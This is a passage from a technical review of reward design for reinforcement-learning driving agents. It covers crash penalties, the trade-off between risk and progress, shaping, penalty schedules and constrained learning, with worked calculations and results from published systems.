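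The network therefore learns a range of driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's weights, so each has to cope with nearby drivers that may put little weight on avoiding crashes. An operator can choose the exchange rate at deployment by entering different weights, which changes the driving style without retraining the network.

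Gigaflow crashed in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios (1.3%) and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios (0.4%). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every crash and judged only five of the Waymax crashes to be both avoidable and the system's fault. In many of the others, another vehicle swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. When driving among copies of itself, the system went more than 3 million km between incidents.

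Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. A car in their simulation earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. A crash with another vehicle subtracts

C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s)

where C is the driver's crash weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If C is at least 0.5, the crash also ends the driver's episode. With a lower C, the driver can carry on.

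The next table shows how much crash risk each driver should accept at 10 m/s to reach a waypoint it would otherwise miss. It assumes that a crash loses that waypoint, that four more lie ahead, and that there is no discounting. It ignores the much smaller rewards for steady driving.

| Crash weight C | Crash penalty | Crash probability accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
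| 0.5 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 8% |

The drop between 0.25 and 0.5 is steep because a driver with the higher weight also loses the four later waypoints. With more waypoints ahead, the last two rates would be lower. Even so, the strictest driver in this simulation accepts far more risk for five seconds of progress than any real driver would. An operator can't safely fix this by entering a weight of 100, because the network has never trained with a weight above 1.

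Sisask and colleagues recorded crashes by weight near the end of training. Pairs in which both drivers had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a weight below 0.1. If weights are spread evenly, only 19% of pairs include such a driver, so by our calculation those pairs crashed about four times as often as the rest. This may be partly because drivers with low weights stay on the road after a crash and can crash again.

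If one driver had a low crash weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation and that one driver has limited ability to prevent it alone. Raising the crash weight in a single car may therefore prevent fewer crashes than the formula implies when other drivers are careless.

For their benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the weights to the highest values used in training. Their better network still collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, five times as often as Gigaflow. In the same table, the recorded human drivers have a collision rate of 0.61%, which roughly indicates how many collisions come from the recordings.

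*CounterPlay* (2026) instead compares driving systems under a "normal" profile with moderate weights. A crash rate for this kind of system means little unless the paper also gives the weights used in the test.

Supplying the weights as inputs may also lower performance, since one network has to learn many tasks. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tested a Gigaflow-style network that received weights for goals, collisions and leaving the road. It reached its goals without colliding in 94.7% of cases, compared with 98% to 99% for other methods of producing varied drivers. Gigaflow's results show that a larger network with far more training can avoid this loss.

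*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises the weights in training and fixes them for use. A car that crashes in this simulation stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others, so it loses its future progress even though its episode continues.

### A reward for completing the route

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) object to rewards that sum many terms because designers have to tune the trade-offs and the car finds shortcuts. With Roach, a popular reward of this kind, their car sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it earned points for standing still at red lights, and lights in the simulator were red most of the time.

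Their own reward has one source of points:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft factors − T

The soft factors are below 1 when the car does something undesirable but sometimes necessary, such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and sets T to 1. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't keep collecting points forever.

A clean trip returns 100, a crash halfway returns 49 and staying parked returns 0, so the reward fails the preference-ordering test. On the test routes of 1 to 2 km, a crash scores higher than staying parked once the car has driven 10 to 20 metres cleanly. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that the car doesn't learn to stay parked early in training.

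The result for speed is very different. As with CIRL, if rewards aren't discounted, waiting doesn't lower the total reward unless the car runs out of time, so saving a second justifies no extra crash risk. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car hurry.

How much risk this adds depends on the discount factor. If, for example, the factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, the route is 1.5 km long and the car travels at the trained car's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of the road ahead is only about 3 points. Waiting one second loses 0.29 points and a crash loses 4, so waiting is worthwhile only if it avoids a crash risk above 7%. Without the 1-point crash penalty, the threshold would be nearly 10%, so the penalty has a noticeable effect even though it is small next to the 100 points available before discounting.

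Jaeger and colleagues' car was much safer than earlier cars trained by reinforcement learning. In the CARLA simulator, it had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as a car trained with Roach, and very few with pedestrians. A hand-written planner with extra information about the test scenarios had half as many vehicle collisions as their car, but drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h.

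Because each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes early, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant bonus to the reward for every frame the car survives. A parked car also gets this bonus. If the route is still worth 100 points, staying parked scores higher than crashing halfway only when the bonus for all 15 seconds exceeds 98 points. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, the car's collision score was 97.4 out of 100, compared with 98.8 for the recorded human drivers.

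### How a lenient reward can produce a careful driver

The table lists the calculated rates beside the crash rates of the trained systems. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the scenarios in Waymax and nuPlan last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres.

| Design | Accepted for full progress instead of none | Accepted for progress of 0.9 instead of 0.8 | Crashes after training |
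|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 50% | 5.3% | 1.7% (Waymax), 2.0% (nuPlan) |
| NAVSIM, first version | 42% | 4.3% | a score, not a system |
| NAVSIM, second version | 31% | 3.2% | a score, not a system |
| *Beyond Policy Support*, one chunk | 26% | 3.1% | not reported separately |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | set by an input | set by an input | 0.4% (Waymax), 1.3% (nuPlan) |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1 | 8% for one waypoint | – | 2.2% (Waymax) |
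| Jaeger and colleagues | any, with a crash halfway | – | a seventh of Roach's vehicle collisions (CARLA) |

The trained systems crash much less often than their rewards would allow. This is possible because the safer action often loses no points, so even a tiny crash penalty is enough to favour it. For example, a car that keeps to its lane on a clear road is safer than one that scrapes the kerb, and usually no slower. The exchange rate affects the choice of action only when safety and progress conflict.

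Sisask and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Drivers with very low weights for leaving the road did so more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the frequency stopped falling. They suggest that a driver has little to gain from hitting the edge of the road, so a heavier penalty makes no further difference. Guo and colleagues' thresholds show where the weight does matter. Their planner could avoid some crashes while losing almost no progress, but avoiding the next few meant giving up a lot of progress, so whether it avoided them depended on the weight of a crash.

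Speed and safety often conflict when safe gaps are rare, as at the six-lane crossing where Isele and colleagues' cautious rule usually failed to cross in time. The same happens when other road users don't cooperate, but when they do, a driver can be both fast and safe. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* used self-play to train drivers, some with a simple reward and others with a more complex one. Both kinds had few at-fault collisions among copies of themselves, but neither did well among vehicles controlled by a standard traffic model.

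Sisask and colleagues saw this reliance on cooperation at junctions. They sent two copies of their driving network towards each other in 63 scenarios, one on the main road and one on a side road that should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road yielded. Two copies of one network can settle on any convention, but a human driver on the side road would expect to give way.

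A strict rate also has no effect on danger that the reward doesn't measure. Sisask and colleagues tested with the red-light penalty at its maximum, but their car sometimes crossed into the oncoming lane, where no penalty applied, to get around the stop line. They estimate that this maneuver accounts for 16% of the red-light violations they inspected.

Training makes a large difference to results under the same reward, so a low crash rate does not show that the reward is strict. Jaeger and colleagues raised their car's driving score from 31 to 64 by training on 30 times as much data in larger batches. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained by self-play without human data had at-fault collisions in 42.8% of tests when trained on 10 maps and 3.8% when trained on 50,000.

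More training removes crashes caused by poor driving, since these don't increase any reward. It doesn't remove crashes whose penalty is outweighed by the reward for progress, and a more capable learner may find more ways to gain reward by risking them. An average over ordinary traffic can't separate the two kinds. Tests where waiting is safe but slow would better reveal the second kind. Sisask and colleagues ran 64 such scenarios, in which a pedestrian walked over a crosswalk, and the car drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% of them.

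## Why designers keep crash penalties small

Raising a crash penalty can stop a learner from driving at all. Knox and colleagues consider this objection to their own test. If the reward is set to require human-level safety, a beginner could correctly learn that it isn't safe enough to drive, and it would then stay parked and learn nothing more. A second objection is that crashes become too rare to learn from once a car drives well. Both problems are real, but they explain only part of why designers keep crash penalties small.

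### A beginner that learns to stay parked

In the invented 500-metre trip, a car that drives at 10 m/s scores 40 if it arrives and 20 minus the crash penalty if it crashes halfway. A car that stays parked loses 12 points by the 60-second time limit. The table shows the calculated average return for drivers of different skill under three penalties. Under the largest penalty, driving and parking have the same average return when the driver crashes once per 100,000 km, the illustrative target used earlier for the intersection.

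| Trips that end in a crash | Penalty 40 | Penalty 4,000 | Penalty 10.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −8 | −3,176 | −8.3 million |
| 5% | 37 | −161 | −520,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 36 | −10,360 |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 40 | 30 |

With a penalty of 40, even a car early in training that crashes on four trips out of five scores higher than a parked car, so the reward favours continuing to drive. With a penalty of 10.4 million, even a car that crashes only once in 1,000 trips scores lower than a parked one. That ranking is right for real roads, where such a car would crash every 500 km, but it makes the penalty useless for training, because a parked car gathers no driving experience to learn from.

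*Balancing Progress and Safety* ranks progress near the top of its priorities because a car that gets too little reward for progress may learn to stay still. Jaeger and colleagues kept their crash penalty at 1 point for the same reason.

Cars in training sometimes fail by not getting anywhere. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained several simulated cars to reach a destination in a town without other traffic. On routes of only 10 to 20 metres, one comparison system arrived in 2 of 20 episodes, crashed in 4, and got stuck or ran out of time in the other 14. Saleem and Kim didn't test whether the crash penalty caused this, so the result shows only that a car can have a low crash rate because it hardly drives.

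One possible fix is to penalise standing still. Saleem and Kim's reward includes an idle penalty that starts after 1.75 seconds in the early stages and grows until it reaches 1 point per step, with 20 steps per second. By calculation, a car in the first stage that stands still for about seven seconds loses 60 points through this penalty, the same as for crashing. The penalty switches off at red lights, and in a town without traffic there is little else to wait for. If there were pedestrians and other cars, the car would lose many points by waiting for them. *Balancing Progress and Safety*, by contrast, gives no penalty for running out of time, because a car may have to wait a long time at an intersection.

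### Crashes too rare to learn from

The second problem appears when the car drives well. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes it for a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes and how smoothly. A trip with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p × r.

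To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer needs a crash penalty r much larger than 1/p. If p × r is much smaller than 1, the learner may prefer a reckless policy, because completing more overtakes raises its average reward by more than the extra accidents lower it.

But a large penalty makes returns vary enormously from trip to trip. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average squared return, and the average return can't be further from zero than p × r + (1 − p). This gives

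Var(R) ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

When p is small and the penalty r is at least 1/p, the variance is roughly p × r². Even at r = 1/p, the smallest penalty that matters, the variance is about 1/p.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one in a billion as an example of a suitable accident probability. The penalty then has to be at least a billion points. With a penalty of exactly a billion, the standard deviation of the return is about 32,000 points, although the returns of ordinary trips differ by at most 2 points.

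Suppose the learner updates its policy after every million trips. In 999 out of 1,000 such batches there is no accident, so the penalty has no effect. In the remaining batch, one accident lowers the average return by 1,000 points. The learner therefore makes a long series of updates that favour bolder driving, followed by one very large correction based on a single trip.

If the chance of an accident on each trip is p, the learner also needs about 1/p trips to encounter one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use episodes of about 25 seconds for merging, so a billion episodes would add up to roughly 800 years of simulated driving.

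Their learning method, policy gradient, makes the actions in a trip more or less likely in proportion to the trip's return, so noisy returns make its updates noisy too. A standard remedy is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, from each trip's return before the update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to estimating the baseline, which the learner would have to do from the same rare accidents. They do reduce another source of noise by having fewer decisions in each episode. Once the car has decided to change lanes, for example, it can learn how to treat each nearby vehicle from episodes of two or three seconds. To deal with the noise from rare accidents, they remove safety from the learned part and enforce it with hard constraints on the planned path.

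*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) proposes estimating each training update from only the rare, critical events. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to the update on average, leaving it out reduces noise without adding bias. That condition fits a network that learns only from danger, but not one rewarded for speed and comfort, since ordinary trips contain most of the information about both. Designers also have to produce the rare events, for example by staging dangerous situations in a simulator and correcting for how often they would really occur.

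The variance argument is strongest when accidents are extremely rare. If the probability of an accident is one in 10,000, a penalty of 10,000 points gives a standard deviation of about 100 points per trip. A batch of a million trips would contain about 100 accidents, and its average return would typically be within 0.1 points of the true value. That requires a lot of simulation, but far less than 800 years for one accident. The rarity of accidents doesn't explain why Isele and colleagues subtracted 10 points for a collision rather than 1,000.

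A large crash penalty causes trouble early in training, when crashes are common, because it hides the effect of the smaller reward terms. Suppose a car crashes on 5% of its 500-metre trips, and training needs to detect an improvement worth 2 points. With a penalty of 40, the sampling error of the average return falls to 2 points after about 43 trips. With a penalty of 4,000, that takes about 190,000 trips. Until crashes become less frequent, training with the larger penalty can hardly distinguish a faster route from a slower one.

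### What trial and error tunes

Designers usually notice these problems when the car won't move or training won't stabilize, and they adjust the reward until the problems go away. Eight of the research teams in the survey by Knox and colleagues described how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and then changed the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

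This way of working favours small crash penalties, as the 500-metre trip shows. If the learner still crashes on one trip in five when the designer tests it, driving scores higher than parking only if the penalty is below 240. If it crashes on one trip in 1,000, the limit is about 52,000. After more training, the same designer could therefore use a penalty about 200 times larger. The penalty the designer settles on depends on how well the car drove during the tests, even though a crash is equally bad in both cases.

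Knox and colleagues describe this as a risk of overfitting, because the weights may suit the algorithm, training time and traffic used for tuning but have unknown effects under other conditions. They suspect that designers usually train for longer after choosing the final reward, which is when the penalty most needs to rise. Comparisons between algorithms are also less reliable, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer tuned it with.

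They accept trial and error for tuning hints that are separate from the reward for outcomes, and for correcting the reward after the designer has learned something new about what people want from watching the car. For example, a designer might see a car brake late and realise that passengers would be frightened. Halving the crash penalty because the car won't leave its parking space is different, because the designer has learned about how the car learns rather than about what people want.

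Designers still often tune reward weights by hand. *Balancing Progress and Safety* tuned the weight on collisions and arrivals empirically, and Saleem and Kim set their crash penalty by hand.

### Hints that leave the ranking alone

Knox and colleagues recommend first writing down the true reward, with the risk tolerance that people want on real roads, and keeping it separate from any rewards added to help the car learn. Researchers should then report the totals for both kinds of reward and, if possible, judge the trained car by the true reward.

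Potential-based shaping, the method of Ng and colleagues described earlier, is the standard way to add rewards that help a car learn without changing the task. The extra rewards add up to the same total for every trip from a given start, as long as the potential is zero wherever a trip can end.

A potential can penalize danger before a crash happens. Suppose the crash penalty is 1,000 points, and following another car too closely leads to a crash 10% of the time. The designer can give that situation a potential of −100. Without discounting, the car loses 100 points when it gets too close and regains them when it backs off. If it crashes instead, it loses another 900, for the same total of 1,000. The car learns straight away that tailgating is bad, without having to crash first.

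Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it adds the same total to every trip's return, whether the car drives or stays parked. If the true reward ranks a beginner's dangerous driving below parking, the shaped reward does too. Adding a constant also leaves the variance of the whole trip's return unchanged.

### Raising the penalty during training

Designers must change the reward temporarily to encourage an untrained car to practise driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. While the penalty is low, the best policy may be reckless, but this stops mattering if training finishes under the true reward.

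A schedule can raise the crash penalty only as fast as the car's driving improves. In the 500-metre trip, a car that crashes on a fraction q of its trips will do better by staying parked if the penalty rises much above 52/q. A penalty of 10.4 million therefore can't be used until the car crashes less than once in about 200,000 trips. Crashes are then so rare that the variance problem returns. A schedule can get the car to drive, but the last part of training remains difficult.

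In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) used a schedule of this kind to train simulated cars and trucks. The penalties for collisions and for hitting the road edge rose to 2.69 times their starting values, while a reward for progress faded to zero. They tested the result on 512 recorded ten-second highway scenarios.

| | With the full schedule | Without it |
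|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.8% | 85.5% |
| Hit another vehicle | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Hit the road edge | 1.2% | 7.8% |

Besides raising the penalty, the schedule made traffic denser and lane changes more frequent late in training. The rising penalty may have prevented some of the crashes, but the results can't show how many because the comparison removes all of these changes at once.

Saleem and Kim also change their reward in stages, as routes grow from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres. Over the five stages, the reward gives more weight to following the route, driving smoothly and obeying traffic lights, and less to progress. The crash penalty stays at 60. During training, the car reached its goal in all 20 recorded episodes on the longest routes. In a separate test after training, a version without the staged routes or the staged weights succeeded in 55% of episodes, and removing only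 one of the two also made the results worse.

This is good evidence that training in stages helps a car learn to follow a route, but we can learn little from it about crash penalties, because the penalty never rose and the car could only hit fixed parts of the town. Saleem and Kim describe an earlier system, CuRLA, as adding a collision penalty partway through training, which is the simplest kind of schedule.

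### Starting from a driver that already works

Another way to keep an untrained network from learning to stay parked is to have it imitate human drivers first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this, then improved their networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator where two groups of cars took turns learning and serving as traffic. They tested the networks on a difficult merge where cars from both sides need to cross over. They present the test as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, because it relied on private software and data.

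Starting with a policy that imitates human drivers lets designers use a larger crash penalty, but how much larger depends on how well the policy imitates them. In the 500-metre trip, a starting policy that crashes on 2% of trips still gets more reward on average from driving than from parking with a penalty of up to about 2,600. That is roughly ten times the limit for a policy that crashes on 20% of trips, but the illustrative target needs a penalty of 10.4 million, about 4,000 times larger. Imitation policies also drive worse than the people they copy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people are hard to copy exactly because they don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and that small errors can build up over a drive.

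LeTS-Drive shows that fairly large crash penalties are practical when the car has a good start in training. Its car learned from a planner that searches through possible futures, and its crash penalty equaled the penalty for 39 minutes of delay. Even under that reward, a car that crashed on 3.8% of trips would score better than one that stayed parked.

### Penalising danger before the crash

A dense risk term penalises the car at every step in which it is in danger, which gives the learner far more feedback than crashes alone. *Balancing Progress and Safety* tests such a term at intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The car uses a camera and a laser scanner, and chooses a target speed and a position in its lane. It was trained on seven intersections and tested on three others.

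Half of the risk term depends on fixed clearances around other vehicles and obstacles, and the other half on how the vehicles are moving. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second half uses the time to collision, with a penalty that begins at seven seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. For an obstacle ahead, it uses a pessimistic stopping distance, which assumes that the car accelerates for another 0.3 seconds before braking gently. At 4 m/s, that distance works out to 5.7 metres.

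The risk term has the same weight as the progress term. At its maximum, it cancels the entire reward for driving at full speed, so the car gains nothing by continuing through danger.

The comparison below is between a reward that covers collisions, traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort, and the same reward with the risk term added. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

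| Traffic density | Collisions without the term | Collisions with it | Left the road without the term | Left the road with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two-fifths. The car's average speed rose slightly in the lightest traffic and fell by less than 5% in the heaviest, so it didn't avoid collisions by driving very slowly. But it left the road more often, perhaps while keeping its distance from other vehicles. This offset part of the reduction in collisions, and more than half of it in the heaviest traffic. The share of successful crossings still rose at every traffic density, including from 36.3% to 48.4% in the heaviest traffic.

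These crash rates are very high. Even in the lightest traffic, the improved car collided on about one attempt in five, whereas the drunk teenager in the earlier comparison drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes. The experiment shows that a risk term helps a car that drives badly. The term might not help a car that already crashes only once in 100,000 trips, because the remaining crashes may involve dangers it doesn't measure.

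### Learning with no crash penalty

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went further in *DriveVLM-RL* and removed the crash penalty in one test. They object to learning from collisions because a real car can't practise by crashing. Distance alone is also a poor guide to danger, since a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road may be equally far away.

Their reward uses vision-language models, which process images and text together. One model continually compares an overhead view of the scene with descriptions of good and bad situations. When a small detector finds a possible danger, a larger model examines several frames and describes the risk. The system combines both models' outputs with data on the car's motion to produce the reward. The large models run only during training, because they can take up to two seconds to respond and a car needs a new command at least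 every tenth of a second.

In the CARLA simulator, Huang and colleagues' system had an average collision severity of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest competing system that used such models. They report that collision rates stayed low in the test without a crash penalty, which they call "no-reward-after-collision". Their method had the lowest rate of collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, of all the methods they compared.

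Even with a penalty of zero, a crash lowers the car's total reward, because the car forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip and the danger signals have already reduced its reward on the way to the crash. The result is therefore evidence that a car can learn to avoid crashes without a large penalty, but not that a zero penalty gives crashes the right weight when avoiding one would take a long delay.

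If the danger signals can teach the car to avoid crashes, the crash penalty doesn't have to be small enough for an untrained car to learn from, so the designer can set it to reflect how bad a crash is. But Huang and colleagues don't let the models that produce these signals control the car, partly because the models sometimes describe things that aren't there, and during training such a mistake would distort the reward.

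### The penalties these methods were tested with

None of these experiments used a penalty near a realistic level. The next table compares the reward for arriving with the crash penalty in three of them. The last column gives the calculated crash probability below which a car scores better by trying to arrive than by not arriving. The calculation assumes that a car that neither arrives nor crashes scores 0, that a crash forfeits the reward for arriving, and that the other reward terms don't matter.

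| Reward | Arriving | Crash penalty | Crash probability accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balancing Progress and Safety*, crash at top speed | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Qiu and colleagues, start of training | 3.3 | 1 | 77% |
| Qiu and colleagues, end of training | 3.3 | 2.69 | 55% |
| Saleem and Kim, 10–20 m routes | 75–80 | 60 | 56–57% |
| Saleem and Kim, 100–150 m routes | 1,040–1,560 | 60 | 95–96% |

For the 500-metre trip, the illustrative target of one crash per 100,000 km corresponds to a crash risk of 0.0005%. The schedule that Qiu and colleagues used moves toward that target but stops at 55%. Saleem and Kim's schedule becomes more lenient because the reward for arriving grows with route length and training stage. The larger reward on a long route strengthens the incentive to brake briefly for a hazard, since a crash would forfeit it, but also the incentive to take a risk when waiting would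 mean never arriving.

The remedies have therefore helped agents learn from rewards with small crash penalties. Potential-based shaping provably preserves the ranking of policies whatever the crash penalty, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent will find a good policy in reasonable time. Knox and colleagues say researchers have yet to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes their tests.

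Designers can train a car with a small crash penalty and then score the finished policy with a realistic one. Because the realistic penalty plays no part in training, it can't teach the car to avoid crashes by standing still. Crashes are rare, though, so the scoring takes a lot of simulated driving. Measuring a crash rate to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, which means 10 million km at one crash per 100,000 km. The largest simulations can cover distances on that scale, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulated cars went more than 3 million km between incidents.

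## Risk limits and priority orders in place of weights

Some researchers cap the crash risk, rank safety above every other aim, or train several policies and choose among them afterwards, instead of using a penalty to set the accepted risk. Each method still involves a decision about how much crash risk to accept for a given gain in progress, though sometimes in a form that is easier to check.

### The price that a limit creates

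Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two totals for each trip. The return covers what the car should gain, such as progress. The cost covers what the designer wants to cap. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, state the problem as finding the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within a budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

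Here π is the policy, J_R its average return and J_C its average cost. If a crash ends the episode with a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then J_C is the probability of a crash on each trip and d is a risk limit.

One exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to explain why a large negative reward for a collision is not the same as a safety constraint. When the designer chooses the size of the penalty, the crash probability depends on that choice. A safety constraint instead lets the designer set the crash probability directly, and the size of the penalty follows from that limit.

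That price appears in the most common method of solving the problem, which combines both totals into one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the same formula with the signs reversed. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls once the policy meets the limit (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). At any given moment, the policy is maximising its return minus λ times its crash probability, which is an ordinary reward with a crash penalty of λ points.

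The 500-metre trip shows where the multiplier settles. Without the crash penalty, the cautious car scores 40, and the hurried car scores 42 if it arrives and 21 if it crashes halfway. If the hurried car crashes on 1% of trips, its average return is 41.79. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips, the hurried car exceeds it, but a policy can choose at random between the two ways of driving. The best policy within the limit hurries on one trip in ten, which gives a crash probability of exactly 0.1% and an average return of 40.18.

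The multiplier for this solution is 179. Hurrying adds 1.79 points to the average return and one percentage point to the crash probability, so a crash penalty of 179 makes hurrying and not hurrying equally good. With a lower penalty the car would always hurry, and with a higher one it never would. The value follows from the limit and from what the car can gain by taking risks on this trip, so nobody has to choose it.

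If the limit were 2%, the hurried car would already meet it and the multiplier would be zero. The car would then lose only the reward it forfeits by crashing. A third policy that crashed on one trip in 10,000 and averaged 41.7 would score below the hurried car by less than a tenth of a point, even though it would prevent 99% of the crashes. A limit gives the car no reason to be safer than the limit requires, even when the extra safety would lower its average reward only slightly.

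Designers sometimes also cap the multiplier, which brings back a fixed penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose agents are not cars, sets the limit at zero collisions, so any collision raises the multiplier until it reaches the cap and acts as an ordinary crash penalty. The driving planner in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has limits on several kinds of violation, but its multipliers are also bounded, and together they act as a penalty that falls mostly on the worst violation.

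### Constrained driving in practice

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross an intersection without traffic lights. They compared their system with several others, including a standard learning algorithm and a version with a Lagrange multiplier. A "violation" here is an episode that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

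| | Standard algorithm | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, normal traffic | 21.1% | 12.4% |
| Violations, left turn in dense traffic | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| Got stuck, normal traffic | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| Got stuck, left turn in dense traffic | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The limit reduced violations by at least a third, but partly because some cars stopped making progress. In normal traffic, the share of cars that reached their destination stayed at about 75%.

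It is harder to tell whether the car kept to its limit. The cap is 0.2 on a discounted cost that adds 5 points for a collision, 5 for a road violation and smaller amounts for coming within three metres of a vehicle or the road's edge. If collisions were the only cost, the cap would allow them in 4% of episodes without discounting, or in 6.6% with discounting if they all happened five seconds in. A violation rate of 12.4% would fit within the cap only if the violations came, on average, more than about 11 seconds into the episode and near approaches added nothing. Li and colleagues don't include the cost among their evaluation measures, so the cap doesn't correspond to any crash rate that a reader could check.

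Tetteh and Fleming trained cars in the MetaDrive simulator with a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode, but the cars exceeded it in tests on the medium and hard settings. On those settings, 26.0% and 31.6% of test episodes had a cost above 100, so the averages were above 26 and 31.6 even if every other episode had a cost of zero. On the easy setting the share was 14.0%, which isn't enough to tell whether the average exceeded the limit.

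They also tested adding a reward term based on a model that compares images with written descriptions. On the hard setting, it lowered the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with zero cost and a very low return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars driving less. Crash rates under a limit should therefore be reported with a measure of progress.

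### What exactly the limit covers

A limit on average cost allows large differences between trips. An average of 25 could mean that every trip costs 25, or that one trip in four costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability that a trip's total cost exceeds a budget. If only crashes add to the cost and each trip can have at most one, the two kinds of limit are the same.

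The effect of a risk limit depends on the period it covers. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the collision probability at each time step. A 50-second trip has 500 steps of a tenth of a second. If the limit were 0.1% per step, a car that used its full allowance at every step would crash on 39% of these trips, assuming the risks were independent. A limit per trip avoids this problem but lets the car take nearly all its risk at one junction. A single Lagrange multiplier also can't enforce a separate limit in every situation, because it penalises only the average risk, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*.

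A risk limit applied on the road depends on the planner's estimate of the crash probability. If the planner estimates 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, the car can exceed the limit without detecting it. For this reason, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* also tests whether predicted collision risks match how often collisions happen.

### Why strict priority keeps the car parked

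A simpler rule is that the car takes whichever trip has the lower crash probability and compares progress only when the probabilities are equal. Philosophers and economists call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

Suppose a parked car has no crash risk and every drive has some risk, p > 0. If lower risk takes strict priority over progress, staying parked always ranks above driving, even if p is one in a billion and the trip is to a hospital. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) makes the same point about a rule that a vehicle may never injure a human being. A car that followed this rule might never shift into gear, since entering traffic carries some risk of hurting someone.

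Strict priority for safety also fails on the road. Two paths almost never have the same estimated risk, so a car already moving would accept any delay to reduce that risk by even a billionth. At the implied exchange rate, no amount of progress justifies any extra crash probability.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested a fixed safety filter. The filter uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to calculate which actions keep the car at a safe distance, and overrides the learned policy when it selects any other action. With the filter at full strictness, the car got stuck in 82% to 88% of episodes and still had violations in 3% to 9%. Their complete system relaxes the filter when the policy's estimates have low uncertainty and tightens it when the uncertainty is very high, though a person still had to choose how far to relax it. With one version of the filter,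 this system got stuck in 3.2% of episodes in normal traffic and had violations in 4.5%.

Designers usually relax strict priority by adding a threshold. If they treat all crash probabilities below 0.1% as equal, the car chooses whichever option below that threshold makes the most progress. This is nearly the same as maximising progress under a risk limit of 0.1%. But when no option meets the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, while the priority order still selects the least dangerous option.

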